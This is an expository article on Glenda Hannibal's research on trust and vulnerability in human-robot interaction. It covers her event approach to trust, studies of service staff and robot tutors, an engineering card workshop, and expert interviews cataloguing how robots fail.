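# Glenda Hannibal on human vulnerability in robot design and deployment

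## Hannibal's account of trust and what it can tell a designer

Glenda Hannibal is a philosopher who works in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other. She has bachelor's and master's degrees in philosophy from Aarhus University and a doctorate in computer science from TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. She is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Salzburg, where she leads the project "Suspicious of Artificial Intelligence" (June 2026 to April 2028).

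In her doctoral dissertation, *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, Hannibal (2022) argues that trust arises only where someone is vulnerable to harm. Most HRI researchers study trust because they expect people to accept and use the robots they trust. They usually aim for trust calibration, which means matching how far people trust a robot to what it can and will do. Hannibal instead asks what has to be going on between a person and a robot for it to count as trust. This question matters to designers because a team that is unclear about what trust is will have trouble measuring it.

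### Reliance and interpersonal trust

People say that they trust an alarm clock to ring and a chair to hold them. Philosophers call this reliance, which means counting on something to perform as predicted without assuming anything about its motives. Reliance depends on a person's plans, so someone who means to be at work by nine relies on the clock, the car and the lift, and stops relying on them once the plan is over. If the clock fails, its owner is disappointed and may blame the manufacturer, but there is no point in blaming the clock.

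Interpersonal trust, the kind people place in each other, involves assumptions about motives or intentions. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 work shaped the modern debate, described it as reliance on another person's goodwill, which that person can honour or betray. Hannibal borrows an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley to show how this differs from relying on an object. If a friend promises to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and want an apology. If the vase breaks because a shelf collapses, the loss is just as great, but the owner doesn't expect an apology from the shelf.

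A robot vacuum cleaner is in the same category as the shelf. Lee and colleagues (2021), whom Hannibal cites, find it absurd to blame or punish a Roomba for a dirty floor. But suppose the manufacturer gives the machine a face and a voice, and one morning it says it skipped the bedroom because someone was asleep. (This example is not Hannibal's.) Its motor and brushes haven't changed, but it has now given a considerate reason for what it did, and its owner can wonder whether that was the true reason.

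The manufacturer has added apparent agency, meaning that the robot's looks and behaviour give the impression that it acts on intentions of its own. Hannibal stays agnostic about why people do or do not believe that robots are genuine agents. For her purposes, it is enough that people perceive and treat them as agents. A robot does not need a human-like body to seem like an agent. One of her examples is TARS, from the film *Interstellar*, which is shaped like a solid block and comes across as socially intelligent through talk alone.

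Designers create this impression on purpose, because familiar social cues make a robot easier to deal with. Hannibal argues that once a design invites people to read motives into a machine, researchers can no longer study their trust only as a matter of performance. She points to Kessler and colleagues (2017), who found that a trust scale for machine-like automation and one for human-like robots gave different results in a social interaction, so one cannot replace the other. Hannibal does not say so, but this suggests determining whether users will see the robot as a tool or an agent before choosing the questionnaire.

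### Trust as an event

An obvious objection is that robots have no desires and no concern for anybody, so they seem to be the wrong kind of thing to trust in the interpersonal sense. In Hannibal's formal version of the argument, only things with a certain property, such as higher mental states or the capacity for moral reasoning, are fit targets of interpersonal trust. Robots are inanimate objects and lack that property, so they are not fit targets. She calls this way of deciding what is a fit target the property approach.

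Hannibal accepts what the argument assumes about present robots. But she doubts that the conclusion is much use to people who study or build them, since users go on treating robots as agents whatever philosophers decide. The philosopher Jonathan Tallant made the same point about Hawley's shelf when he said that it may be inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf, but that he is quite capable of feeling that way anyway.

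Hannibal proposes an event approach, on which trust emerges in a particular interaction and is not a property of the person or the robot. To apply it, one asks whether what happened between a specific person and a specific robot, at a specific place and time, was an instance of trust. The properties of both still matter as parts of the event, but they no longer determine in advance which machines can take part in an event of trust.

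That requires some way of recognising the event, and Hannibal uses vulnerability for this. She names risk, uncertainty and vulnerability as preconditions of trust, alongside apparent agency. She illustrates them with *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance by Marina Abramović and Ulay. For about four minutes, the two artists hold each other in balance with a drawn bow, the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart, while microphones under their shirts pick up their quickening heartbeats. The risk is that the arrow could kill her, and the uncertainty is whether a hand will slip. Her vulnerability is her openness to that harm.

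A spectator in the third row shows how vulnerability differs from risk. The spectator watches the same dangerous bow and is just as uncertain of the outcome, but the arrow points at Abramović, so only she needs to trust Ulay. Her trust depends on a balance that both of them have to maintain, so it is not simply a trait of her character or a fact about his grip.

The example makes the theory look more convincing than it is, because Ulay can want to spare Abramović, while a robot, as far as anyone can tell, wants nothing. Hannibal also calls apparent agency sufficient for interpersonal trust and the three preconditions necessary for it. These claims cannot both be right, since a robot can seem like an agent to someone who has nothing at stake. Read charitably, she means that all four conditions must hold together. She says she left a fuller theory of the event approach for later work.

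### The guiding definition

From these pieces Hannibal builds what she calls a guiding definition. It uses the three-place form "A trusts B to do C" rather than the simpler "A trusts B", because the longer form draws attention to the robot's behaviour. Paraphrased, the definition applies when A could come to harm if B does not do C, and A cannot be sure that B can and will do it. Under those conditions, A trusts B to do C in situation S if and only if A voluntarily accepts being vulnerable. A and B can be any autonomous agents, C is an act in some domain, and S is a situation with a place and a time.

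An airport robot, an example Hannibal uses elsewhere in the dissertation, illustrates the account. A is a traveller, B is a service robot, C is showing the way to the gate, and S is a crowded terminal shortly before take-off. The possible harm is a missed flight. A traveller who decides to follow the robot accepts being exposed to that harm, and so trusts the robot. Whether the robot deserves that trust is a separate question. A traveller could miss the plane by following an untrustworthy robot in the wrong direction or by ignoring a trustworthy one and getting lost.

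The word "voluntarily" in the definition should concern a designer. Hannibal limits her study to people who are free to choose whether to trust a robot, which excludes, for instance, a care-home resident whom nobody asked. Baier had stressed that trust often holds between unequal parties and that the weaker one does not always enter into it by choice. The definition is therefore less useful to a team that builds robots for patients or small children than to one that builds them for shops, though the patients and children may well be more vulnerable.

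The definition also leaves out motives. A passenger who steps into a lift accepts some vulnerability to harm too, and the definition would fit this case if the lift counted as an autonomous agent. Hannibal writes that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, whether trust is understood as reliance or as interpersonal, so vulnerability cannot distinguish the two. A designer can use vulnerability to find situations where trust is at issue, and then use apparent agency to judge which kind of trust to expect.

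### Should a designer not simply reduce harm?

Much of the research on trust in HRI has tried to strengthen trust by reducing the conditions that make it necessary. Hannibal sorts this work by whether it addresses risk, uncertainty or vulnerability. To lower risk, engineers build in collision avoidance, protect personal data and look for bias in the data that robots learn from. To lower uncertainty, they let robots explain what they are doing, or give them human-like features that feel familiar. Vulnerability has received hardly any attention of its own. Hannibal describes how Wagner and colleagues (2018) took a popular definition of trust based on a willingness to be vulnerable and replaced vulnerability with risk, because risk is easier to implement on a robot.

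Hannibal objects that removing vulnerability would also remove the need for trust. She quotes the sociologist Barbara Misztal, who writes that "in the absence of vulnerability trust is not required". In an example from the philosophical literature, a parent watches the babysitter through a hidden camera. The parent may collect excellent evidence of good conduct, but to that extent is no longer trusting the babysitter.

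An engineer could reasonably argue that making trust unnecessary is no loss, because trust is only a means to something else. If a speed limit or a rule that deletes all recordings makes some harm impossible, nobody has to trust the robot to avoid that harm, and everyone is better off.

This seems right but incomplete, and nothing in Hannibal's account rules it out. Being open to harm is different from being harmed, and she nowhere recommends leaving a hazard in place to give users an occasion for trust. Her account does allow a reply about whatever exposure remains. Robots that move among people will sometimes fail in ways that no engineer foresaw. She also draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that technology which overcomes one human vulnerability tends to create new ones that nobody predicted.

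A worse possibility is that a design removes users' feeling of exposure without reducing the exposure itself. Two works that Hannibal reviews show how this could happen. Fischer and colleagues (2018) found that ongoing spoken explanations from a healthcare robot made non-experts more familiar with its actions and capabilities. Wagner and Robinette (2021) warn that explanations that add no real understanding can create a false sense of certainty, leading people to accept a faulty robot in a dangerous situation. A design team that looked only at how comfortable users felt could mistake this false certainty for real familiarity with the robot.

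Alongside safety, Hannibal wants people to recognise and accept vulnerability. She describes the search for the right level of trust as a negotiation over which vulnerabilities can be on display without significant harm if something goes wrong. A designer can infer an order of work from this, though the dissertation does not give one. The team would first remove whatever harm it can, then establish who is still vulnerable to what, and then make sure those people know it before they agree to anything. Hannibal's argument does not support making people more vulnerable in order to win their trust, since on her account people need trust because they are vulnerable.

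### What Hannibal says the work is good for

For quite some time Hannibal expected to finish with a design matrix that engineers could apply, but she came to see that there would not be one. Her last of five sub-questions is how a focus on vulnerability can contribute to the design of trustworthy robots, and she answers in the concluding chapter that the insights do not translate directly into design guidelines. A guideline usually prescribes a feature, such as a type of face or a tolerable rate of error, but if trust emerges from an encounter, as the event approach holds, no feature can guarantee it.

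Hannibal says her account can help an engineering team early in its work, when it frames its problem and gathers knowledge about trust, and late, when it evaluates a robot in scenarios that leave the user open to harm. She concedes that her findings lack the technical detail needed for the stages in between, when engineers write the software and build the prototype.

Some researchers doubt that interpersonal trust is the right notion for robots. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on sociology to set four conditions for such trust. Both parties must commit themselves to each other. The trusted party must be able to betray the other, which takes self-interest and an intention to harm. The trusting party must submit to the other's judgment. And each must be able to make claims on how the other behaves. They argue that human-robot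 interaction meets none of these conditions, so a sociologist could accuse roboticists of a category error, because what they study may only be reliance.

The two sides disagree more about how much the user's perception should count than about robots. Wacquez and colleagues grant that people project expectations onto robots and can react to a breach much as they would with a person. They propose treating trust as a practical way of engaging with a situation, prior to reflection. Like the event approach, this focuses on concrete encounters, but it conflicts with Hannibal's guiding definition. On their account, a visitor who follows a friendly robot down a corridor without a second thought trusts it, but it is doubtful whether the visitor has voluntarily accepted anything, as Hannibal's definition requires.

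For a designer, the dispute matters most when something goes wrong. If Wacquez and colleagues are right, a robot can disappoint its user but cannot betray anyone. They add that people may or may not trust the institutions that design, build and deploy robots. Neither they nor Hannibal say so, but this suggests that anyone applying the guiding definition to a real product should fill in B twice, once with the robot and once with the organisation that deployed it.

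## Defining the trust problem before a robot is built

In Hannibal's guiding definition, A is the person who trusts, and a design team will usually assume A is the customer. A hotel that buys a robot receptionist wants to know whether guests will trust it. But a guest the robot doesn't help can look for a human, while the employee who has to calm that guest and restart the robot must work with it every shift. It makes sense to find out who is vulnerable to harm before deciding whose trust to study.

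In the opening chapter of her dissertation, Hannibal concentrates on two groups whom robots can leave vulnerable. Workers may lose their jobs to robots, or keep their jobs but lose the most challenging tasks. Children and older people may be left with a robot for company when they need a person. She notes that managers and staff often see the same robot differently, since managers hope to modernise and save on labour while employees worry about their jobs and conditions. For smaller harms that are easy to miss, she cites Smids and colleagues (2020), who point out that a robot may need lighting that strains human eyes, and that the ornaments people keep in their offices can get in its way.

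Hannibal developed these ideas in discussion with Anna Dobrosovestnova, a colleague at TU Wien. In 2020 and 2021 they published conceptual papers on service workers' identity, emotions in service work and robot tutors, with Dobrosovestnova as first author each time. They argued from existing research and did not measure how any worker, teacher or pupil responded to a robot.

### Staff who work beside a robot

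A waiter can be brisk, witty or fatherly and still do the job well. In *The Promise of Human-Robot Co-Working and the Implications for Workplace Identity Performance*, Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal propose that this ability to perform an individual identity through work is an important difference between human workers and robots. They describe social robots as "imprisoned" in the single role of a friendly, consistent helper.

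To explain the danger for human staff, the authors borrow two concepts from feminist studies of the workplace. Naturalisation means, roughly, treating a role that people have learned as part of their nature, and normalisation means making that role the standard for everyone. The authors expect that working beside such a robot may create psychological and political difficulties for people's sense of identity at work. For instance, a manager might start to judge a tired waiter against a robot that never stops smiling.

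*Service robots for affective labor* (Dobrosovestnova, Hannibal and Reinboth, 2021) opens with a flight Dobrosovestnova took from Stuttgart to Vienna on 16 March 2020, the day before Austria closed its borders because of COVID-19. There were six passengers. A flight attendant gave the prescribed safety demonstration and then chatted cheerfully with a young man. On a normal flight the chat might have seemed inappropriate, but that day it was reassuring.

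The authors use the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term emotional labour for managing one's own feelings to meet the demands of a paid job, often to affect how customers feel. Workers can do this by surface acting, where they put on an expression they don't feel, or by deep acting, where their feelings match what the job requires. A conflict between a worker's feelings and the job's requirements can lead to stress and burnout, though many workers take pride in this part of their job.

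Dobrosovestnova and colleagues think a robot that takes over greetings and small talk may add to the emotional labour of staff. At the Henn-na hotel in Japan, one of their cases, robots did much of the work. Managers hoped this would give employees more time for guests, but the employees had to maintain the robots and manage guests' dealings with them. In restaurants studied by Tuomi and colleagues (2020), however, front-line staff did spend more time with customers. The effect seems to depend on how an employer reorganises the work after the robot arrives.

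Designers sometimes give a service robot female features so that people will quickly know what to expect of it. The authors worry that this repeats the idea that service is women's work and adds to the demands on female staff. They also worry that a robot could keep a workplace from changing. The rules about what employees should feel and show can shift when enough employees break them, but a robot with a fixed script keeps following the old rules. This argument fits the service robots of 2021 better than a robot that converses through a current language model, which can depart from a script quite easily. But the employer still sets the robot's manner, and the robot won't get frustrated with the rules and resist them.

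In the paper, the authors mainly ask designers to treat service employees as central stakeholders. They recommend value-sensitive design, in which designers identify the human values at stake and account for them throughout the work. Researchers do not yet have a good understanding of which values matter to hotel or shop staff, so the authors also recommend participatory design, in which those staff help make the decisions. In the authors' view, employees should have a say in the robot's role and whether it displays emotions, and should be free to conclude that their problem has nothing to do with technology. The authors also want employers to give staff more say in decisions about deployment.

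Hannibal published her guiding definition later, but a reader can apply it here. For a receptionist, the harm might be a guest's anger at the robot's mistake. The definition covers only vulnerability that people accept voluntarily, so if management installed the robot without asking staff, a design team should not count their cooperation as evidence of trust.

### A robot tutor that shows disappointment

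In a classroom, the vulnerable person is often a child. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal (2020), in *Teachers' Disappointment*, ask whether a robot tutor should ever tell a pupil that it is disappointed. Designers usually make robot tutors friendly and empathic, but human teachers also get disappointed. The paper cites Prosen and colleagues (2013), who observed 108 teachers in Slovenian primary schools and found that they showed disappointment when pupils ignored instructions, did badly in a test or did not pay attention. Dobrosovestnova and Hannibal argue that this can help a pupil, because it implies that the teacher cares and had expected more, but it can also damage the pupil's self-esteem.

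They think disappointment helps only under certain conditions, which researchers still need to test. The pupil has to trust the teacher and take the disappointment as a sign of confidence. The teacher must have made the expectations clear beforehand, and must not use sarcasm, compare pupils or blame a poor result on laziness. The task has to matter to the pupil and seem manageable. The teacher also has to offer useful feedback.

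A caring relationship is the hardest of these requirements for a robot to meet. A robot can say "I trust you can do better", which the authors suggest as a possible cue, but as far as anyone can tell it has no hopes for the pupil. The authors hold that interpersonal trust requires higher mental states and moral reasoning on both sides, so they treat trust between a child and a robot as only the child's attitude. This is close to the property approach, which Hannibal criticised two years later in her dissertation.

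A critic could object that the child works harder only because they falsely believe the robot cares. Following Coeckelbergh, the authors reply that deception is a problem only for people who assume a sharp divide between reality and appearance, and that children can relate to a robot as a tool and an agent at once. This may answer the objection that the child is confused, but it doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for a designer to upset a child by simulating a concern that nobody feels.

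The paper defines vulnerability as the capacity to be hurt and treats it as part of learning, because pupils must recognise their limits to make progress. Teachers are also vulnerable, because they place hopes in pupils who may not fulfil them. A reader can infer that when a robot takes the teacher's role, only the pupil is vulnerable.

The authors advise designers to start with human teachers. A team should film and interview them to learn how they convey disappointment, and ask both teachers and pupils when showing it is appropriate. In trials with a robot, the pupil should have enough time to learn what it can do, and the team should compare expressions of disappointment with neutral feedback. The authors also want researchers to study how the pupil approaches the task afterwards, not just whether the pupil recognises the emotion.

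Such a study could itself cause shame or anxiety, and children cannot always say when they are uncomfortable. The authors accept that research may show robots should never express disappointment. Researchers still know little about what teachers think of such robots. *Social robots disruptive artificial intelligence educational technology* (2026), a study of trainee teachers in China, Russia and Slovenia, calls research on teachers' perceptions and readiness deficient.

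### The seven stages of engineering work

Engineers need to hear concerns about receptionists or pupils while they can still act on them. Hannibal follows Sheppard and colleagues (2006) in treating engineering as problem solving under constraints, and she divides it into seven stages, which a team may repeat.

| Stage | What the team does | What the trust account offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Problem framing | Asks what kind of problem it has | Helps to recognise situations where trust is at issue |
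| 2. Knowledge gathering | Learns about the relevant sides of the problem | Clarifies what trust consists of |
| 3. Problem solving | Imagines possible technical solutions | – |
| 4. Candidate solution | Plans the technical requirements in detail | – |
| 5. Prototype or system design | Builds a working version | – |
| 6. Evaluation | Tests whether the solution works | Helps to choose scenarios that leave the user open to harm |
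| 7. Optimisation | Improves the solution after testing | – |

Hannibal gives her account no specific task in the stages marked with a dash. But the first stage affects all the later ones. Suppose the hotel's team asks how to make guests trust the robot receptionist. It will probably think about faces and voices. If it asks who has to deal with the consequences when the robot can't answer a question, it may think of a button that calls a colleague, and of making sure that a colleague is on duty. (Hannibal does not give this example.)

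Hannibal's *A Metaphilosophical Analysis of the Trolley Problem for the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople) examines the philosophical methods used in the ethical debate about self-driving cars, much of which has centred on fatal accidents. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The thought experiment fixes the outcomes in advance and leaves a single decision, but outcomes in real traffic are rarely certain. Engineers who ask only whom the car should hit may neglect how fast it should have been going.

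### Five engineers and a set of cards

To find out how engineers might use her account, Hannibal worked with Patrícia Alves-Oliveira, an HRI researcher at the University of Washington with experience in design thinking. They made a set of cards, a common tool for prompting discussion among designers. HRI researchers had used such cards mainly with children and older people, and Hannibal and Alves-Oliveira knew of no earlier attempt to use them with engineers designing trustworthy robots.

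Each card presented one concept from the theory of trust. Blue cards dealt with the situation, and green cards with the human and the robot. The front gave a definition and the back had two questions for reflection. One card covered vulnerability, and others covered relationship, evidence and what is permissible.

Hannibal and Alves-Oliveira tried out the cards in an online pilot workshop in early August 2021. The participants were five engineers with experience in robotics and HRI, all from the Trust Robots Doctoral College at TU Wien, where Hannibal was also a doctoral student. They worked in two groups on a story about a person in a hurry who needed to find a particular place. Each group had to write at least one algorithm, as a flow chart or in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), so that the person would trust the robot to get them there as quickly as possible. At first the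 groups had no cards or other information about trust. They then received the cards, along with a definition of trust and a conceptual model for reference, and worked on a second, similar story.

The engineers said afterwards that the cards had focused their thinking about trustworthy robots. The cards helped them discuss whether the technical requirements they had assumed dealt with trust. Many did not use the concept of trust in their own work, and some felt more confident about linking it to a possible technical solution. Based on this feedback, Hannibal placed the cards in the first two stages of engineering.

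Some participants also remarked that they could not use the cards as a checklist to make sure they had dealt with trust properly. Hannibal sensed an underlying wish for cards that would guide implementation. That wish is understandable, since an engineer who has to deliver an algorithm needs to know when it is good enough. But she and Alves-Oliveira had meant the cards to leave room for exploration rather than prescribe one correct answer. She calls this a fundamental limitation of their approach.

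A checklist need not promise success, though. Pilots use them without supposing that a completed list guarantees a safe flight. A reader could draw up a short list from Hannibal's account that would fit the event approach, as long as nobody took a full set of ticks as proof of trust:

- Who could come to harm if the robot fails?
- Do they know this?
- Can they refuse to use it?
- Who will help them if something goes wrong?

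Hannibal reports no comparison of the algorithms from the two rounds. Even if the later ones had been better, practice could explain the improvement, because the engineers had already done a similar task. The engineers were also few, came from Hannibal's own doctoral college and were already somewhat familiar with trust. The pilot shows that engineers can work with the cards, and it suggests that they want help at a stage the cards do not cover. To learn whether the cards improve a design, researchers would have to give them to only some of the groups and ask outsiders to judge the algorithms without knowing which groups had used them.

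The task also had a weakness that Hannibal does not discuss. The groups had to design a robot that the person would trust, and a robot can win trust by sounding sure of a wrong route. A better brief would also require the groups to decide what the robot should do when it does not know the way.

### Theory in human-robot interaction

The dissertation describes one other workshop that Hannibal led, on theory in HRI generally, not trust and vulnerability. She organised THEORIA, short for "Theory-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction", with Nicholas Rabb and Theresa Law of Tufts University and with Alves-Oliveira. It took place in March 2022 as part of that year's HRI conference. In their published proposal, *Towards a Common Understanding and Vision for Theory-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction (THEORIA)*, Hannibal, Rabb and colleagues (2022) wanted to build a community of researchers interested in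 theory and to discuss why theory matters if HRI is to become an established discipline. In their call for papers, *HRI '22 Workshop on Theory for Human-Robot Interaction*, they promised a highly interactive event and welcomed work that participants had already published elsewhere.

Hannibal planned the workshop partly because of research on trust. She thinks many researchers take a common definition of trust, derive a hypothesis and run a study without examining what the definition assumes. She suspects that most of them measure reliance. She sees nothing wrong with measuring reliance in itself, but objects when they use the results to argue that trust is essential for society to accept robots.

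Participants in the workshop broadly agreed that more theory would make HRI studies more rigorous, because a good theory defines the variables and makes specific predictions. They also discussed whether HRI could face a replication crisis like the one in psychology, where researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. Some said that the field neglects people trained to analyse concepts. Hannibal has sometimes felt excluded herself, but she concedes that theoretical knowledge is difficult to apply when developing robots. One modest lesson for design teams, which Hannibal does not spell out, is to check what researchers meant by trust and how they measured it before adopting a feature because a study found that it increases trust.

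In July 2024 Hannibal attended a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, on trust between people and software robots, which are programs that carry out routine office tasks. According to the notice *Glenda Hannibal was at Dagstuhl*, she gave a short talk called "The Moral Dimension of Trust", in which she stressed the relation between trust and vulnerability. The seminar aimed to develop software robots that work in partnership with human staff without replacing human intelligence. A clerk who has to answer for the invoices such a program pays is still open to harm, even though the program has no body and may give little impression of agency.

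## Finding and explaining a robot's limits

A team needs some idea of how a robot might fail before it can work out who could be harmed. Between December 2019 and June 2020, Hannibal asked eight robotics experts how a robot can be vulnerable. She uses "robot vulnerability" to mean a weakness, seen from outside, that leaves a robot exposed to failure or damage. Robots have no inner life to report on, so she turned to people who build them and have watched them break. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a book chapter she wrote with her supervisor Astrid Weiss, draws on the same interviews.

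Each expert needed a background in robotics, work experience in HRI or social robotics, or a research interest in trust. The interviews took 30 to 40 minutes. Hannibal asked what future uses the experts foresaw for agent-like robots, how and when such a robot could be vulnerable, and which vulnerabilities mattered most. She also asked who would suffer if nobody dealt with them, and what would make the robots less vulnerable. She left "vulnerable" undefined to see whether roboticists could make sense of the word.

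### Thirteen kinds of vulnerability

Hannibal drew 13 categories from the transcripts and grouped them into four themes. The themes cover the robot's hardware (embodiment), how it handles information (processing), the people around it, and the setting in which they use it.

| Theme | Category | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Mechanical | Tyres wear out and batteries age |
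| Embodiment | Sensory | The robot does not detect stairs in time |
| Embodiment | Functional | A faulty cable stops the robot |
| Embodiment | Cybersecurity | A hacker makes a robot arm go berserk |
| Processing | Understanding | The robot cannot interpret a warning sign |
| Processing | Learning | The robot picks up bad behaviour |
| Processing | Decision-making | The robot acts on incomplete information |
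| People | Obstacle | Someone moves a chair into its path |
| People | Perspective-taking | People do not know how the robot sees the world |
| People | Malicious | People kick or sabotage the robot |
| Setting | Infrastructure | The robot needs engineers standing by |
| Setting | Environment | A corridor is too narrow |
| Setting | Time | People pick on the robot while it is new |

Some of these weaknesses can be useful. Michael Zillich of Blue Danube Robotics, an Austrian company, described a soft skin for robots. If something punctures the skin, the robot can no longer move, which makes it safer. Kristin Schaefer-Lay of the US Army Research Laboratory thought that designers should almost always avoid vulnerability in military robots, but that in healthcare it might help people and robots build trust.

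Hannibal conducted only eight interviews and would have liked five to ten more, though she reports that she reached saturation, the point at which further material yields no new categories. All the experts came from or worked in Europe or North America, and she coded the interviews alone. She points out that her categories align well with earlier research on robot failures and cybersecurity, but this is weaker support than it seems because she used that research to help choose the labels. She interviewed no care workers or museum guards, who might have noticed other problems. The list can remind a team what to look for at a site, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

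### A museum and a care home

Marc Hanheide of the University of Lincoln told Hannibal about a robot his team tested in a museum. Workers had opened the floor to reach some wiring, and the robot drove into the hole.

This accident involves three of the categories. The robot's sensors did not properly detect the signs of building work. Even if they had, the robot could not have understood that people put up such signs to keep others away. Whoever secured the site had thought only of human visitors. Hanheide remarked that striped tape is not much of a safety measure for a robot. To teach people about these limits, his team has used virtual reality glasses that show the world from the robot's perspective.

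Hannibal does not turn the story into instructions, but each category suggests a check. The museum's technicians could test whether the robot stops at a drop in the floor. They could block off building work with a barrier that the robot's sensors can detect, or close the area on its map. The museum also needs someone to tell the robot's operator about building work before opening. This is probably the cheapest precaution and the easiest to forget, and it matters most to a visitor with poor eyesight who is following the robot and could fall into the same hole.

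Hannibal held these interviews before developers began putting large vision-language models on robots. Such a model can often recognise striped tape and describe its purpose, but a museum would still have to check that the robot stops in time.

Another of Hanheide's robots broke when it fell down the stairs in a care home for older people. Birgit Graf, who works on service robots at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Germany, described less dramatic problems in care homes and hospitals. Some corridors were too narrow for the robot. Staff and residents sometimes used a robot wrongly because its design was not intuitive. Early trials often needed "ten engineers standing around" to make sure the robot worked.

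Suppose a care home wants a robot to bring residents water every afternoon. (The example and the checks are not Hannibal's.) The manager should have someone measure the corridor with wheelchairs and trolleys in it, and put a gate across the stairs. A member of staff who missed the training should try to restart the robot. The engineers should be out of the building for at least part of the trial. The manager also has to decide who brings the water when the robot gets stuck, since a resident who cannot walk to the tap will otherwise go thirsty.

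People often make up for a robot's weaknesses without being asked. Hanheide mentioned a friend who had more or less unconsciously rearranged her home because her robot kept getting trapped. In a care home, this extra work would fall to the staff, and a trial that counted only successful deliveries would not record it.

### Abuse and mutual trust

Hannibal was surprised by how much the experts worried about malicious people. The people theme was the second most frequent in the interviews, with 59 coded passages according to the dissertation and 57 according to Hannibal and Weiss. Several experts described people kicking, pushing or hitting robots. Hanheide had seen workers sabotage robots so that the robots would not outperform them. He also said that people like to provoke robots that learn from them, and that one such robot had learned something completely inappropriate. Paul Robinette of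 the University of Massachusetts Lowell described a game of capture the flag on open water in which the human players exploited a rule meant to protect them. They put themselves in slightly unsafe positions because they knew the robot would steer away.

These cases need different responses. Hanheide attributes some of the mistreatment to novelty, which should wear off. Making the robot sturdier probably won't ease workers' fears for their jobs. An employer whose robot keeps getting damaged might learn more from talking to the staff than from installing another camera, though Hannibal does not give this advice.

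Because people abuse robots, Hannibal also asks whether trust between people and robots has to be mutual. She argues that when a task depends on cooperation, researchers should study whether robots can trust people as well as whether people can trust robots. But much of the philosophical debate about mutual trust assumes that both parties have equal power and moral standing. A robot cannot choose whether to take part, and it is at most a moral patient, so people may have duties towards it but it has none towards them. If people abuse robots, a robot's trust cannot rest on the expectation that each side will recognise the other's vulnerability. Hannibal leaves open whether HRI would benefit from studying trust from the robot's side.

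Today's robots can hardly trust anyone by Hannibal's own guiding definition, because they do not seem to accept anything voluntarily. A robot could still estimate whether a person's instructions are reliable and ignore a stranger who teaches it insults, which would be useful but closer to reliance than to trust.

Hannibal takes a practical response from Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), who suggest ways to repair trust after what they call user failure. The robot could apologise, show emotions or involve an authority figure. Calling a member of staff seems the most promising option when someone is kicking the robot, since the robot seems to have nothing to apologise for. Some philosophers have proposed rights for robots, a suggestion Hannibal calls rather controversial.

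### Is "vulnerable" the right word for a machine?

Two of the experts were uneasy about applying the word "vulnerability" to robots. Alan Wagner of Penn State University told Hannibal that vulnerability does not suit robots well as a topic because it suggests they have a will or intentions. This was one reason he had preferred a definition of trust based on risk. Graf thought of vulnerability as a very human attribute and proposed speaking instead of situations where the robot could run into problems.

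Hannibal does not answer them directly, but she explains why she chose the word "vulnerability". She agrees that robots feel nothing, and says that the people who design or deal with a robot ascribe vulnerability to it. Researchers usually speak of a robot's failures, errors and faults. She wanted a term that would keep her open to different ways of classifying a robot's shortcomings, including problems that arise only when a person and a robot interact.

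Graf's phrase would describe the hole in the museum floor just as well, and nobody is likely to misunderstand it. Hannibal's word does let a team ask the same question about people and robots, as Schaefer-Lay did when wondering how vulnerable people need to be to a system and how vulnerable it needs to be to them. But users may take the word to mean more than Hannibal intends. Her paper *Categorizing Robots as Living or Non-living* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople) starts from research in which both children and adults categorised robots as living. A company could therefore use "vulnerable" internally but tell customers about specific limits instead. Hannibal says further conceptual work is needed to determine whether the concept is useful for describing robots' weaknesses.

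### Robots that talk about their weaknesses

HRI researchers who study robot vulnerability have mostly treated it as self-disclosure. They script a robot to admit a weakness or a feeling, then measure how people respond. The results that Hannibal and Weiss review are mixed. Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014) found that people considered a robot less trustworthy when it blamed itself during a navigation task. Martelaro and colleagues (2016) found that a robot's vulnerable statements during a learning task increased people's trust and sense of companionship. In a study by Traeger and colleagues (2020), such statements improved communication among the humans on a team.

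Hannibal and Weiss think this approach is too narrow. A scripted confession imitates human vulnerability, but much that can go wrong for a robot has no human equivalent. The approach also treats vulnerability as a property of the robot's behaviour, although vulnerability depends on the situation and changes during the interaction.

Hannibal and Weiss take their alternative from Coeckelbergh, who holds that vulnerability arises in the relation between people and whatever they engage with, and is neither an objective fact about the world nor a subjective feeling. They apply this to both the person and the robot, much as the event approach does with trust. For example, a robot that cannot climb a step has no problem on a level floor. If someone sends it to fetch medicine from a room with a raised threshold, both the robot and the person who needs the medicine become vulnerable.

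Coeckelbergh's account does not fully fit robots, though. Hannibal and Weiss quote him as writing that people, unlike buildings or bridges, make themselves vulnerable by travelling, working and loving. A robot seems more like a bridge in this respect. Hannibal and Weiss accept that robots may not face the same existential consequences as people, but reply that human actions still affect robots and that robots help to create human vulnerability. Their practical point holds even if a robot is like a bridge, because engineers also have to know what traffic a bridge will carry.

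None of this refutes the experiments, in which scripted statements did change how people responded. But it suggests a distinction for designers, which Hannibal and Weiss do not draw themselves, between having a robot profess a feeling it does not have, such as "I get nervous in crowds", and having it disclose a real limit, such as "I can't detect glass doors". A listener who knows about that limit can open the door for the robot.

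### Explanations on request

*Towards a Questions-Centered Approach to Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Hannibal and Lindner, 2022) addresses a conflict between critics of opaque AI, who want systems to be more transparent, and designers, who want to keep up a robot's apparent agency. A robot that announced all its limits as it worked would be tiresome, and people might soon stop treating it as an agent. Hannibal and Lindner propose that a robot should explain itself when someone asks. They treat questions as acts of seeking information and offer a preliminary taxonomy of the questions that call for an explanation from a robot.

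This eases the conflict because answering questions is a normal part of conversation, so the robot can reveal something about how it works while still seeming like a social agent. Suppose, in an example not from their paper, that a visitor following a robot through a hospital asks, "Are there any steps on the way?" A suitable answer would be, "I don't know. I can't detect steps that go down, and my map is two weeks old. The porter at the desk can tell you."

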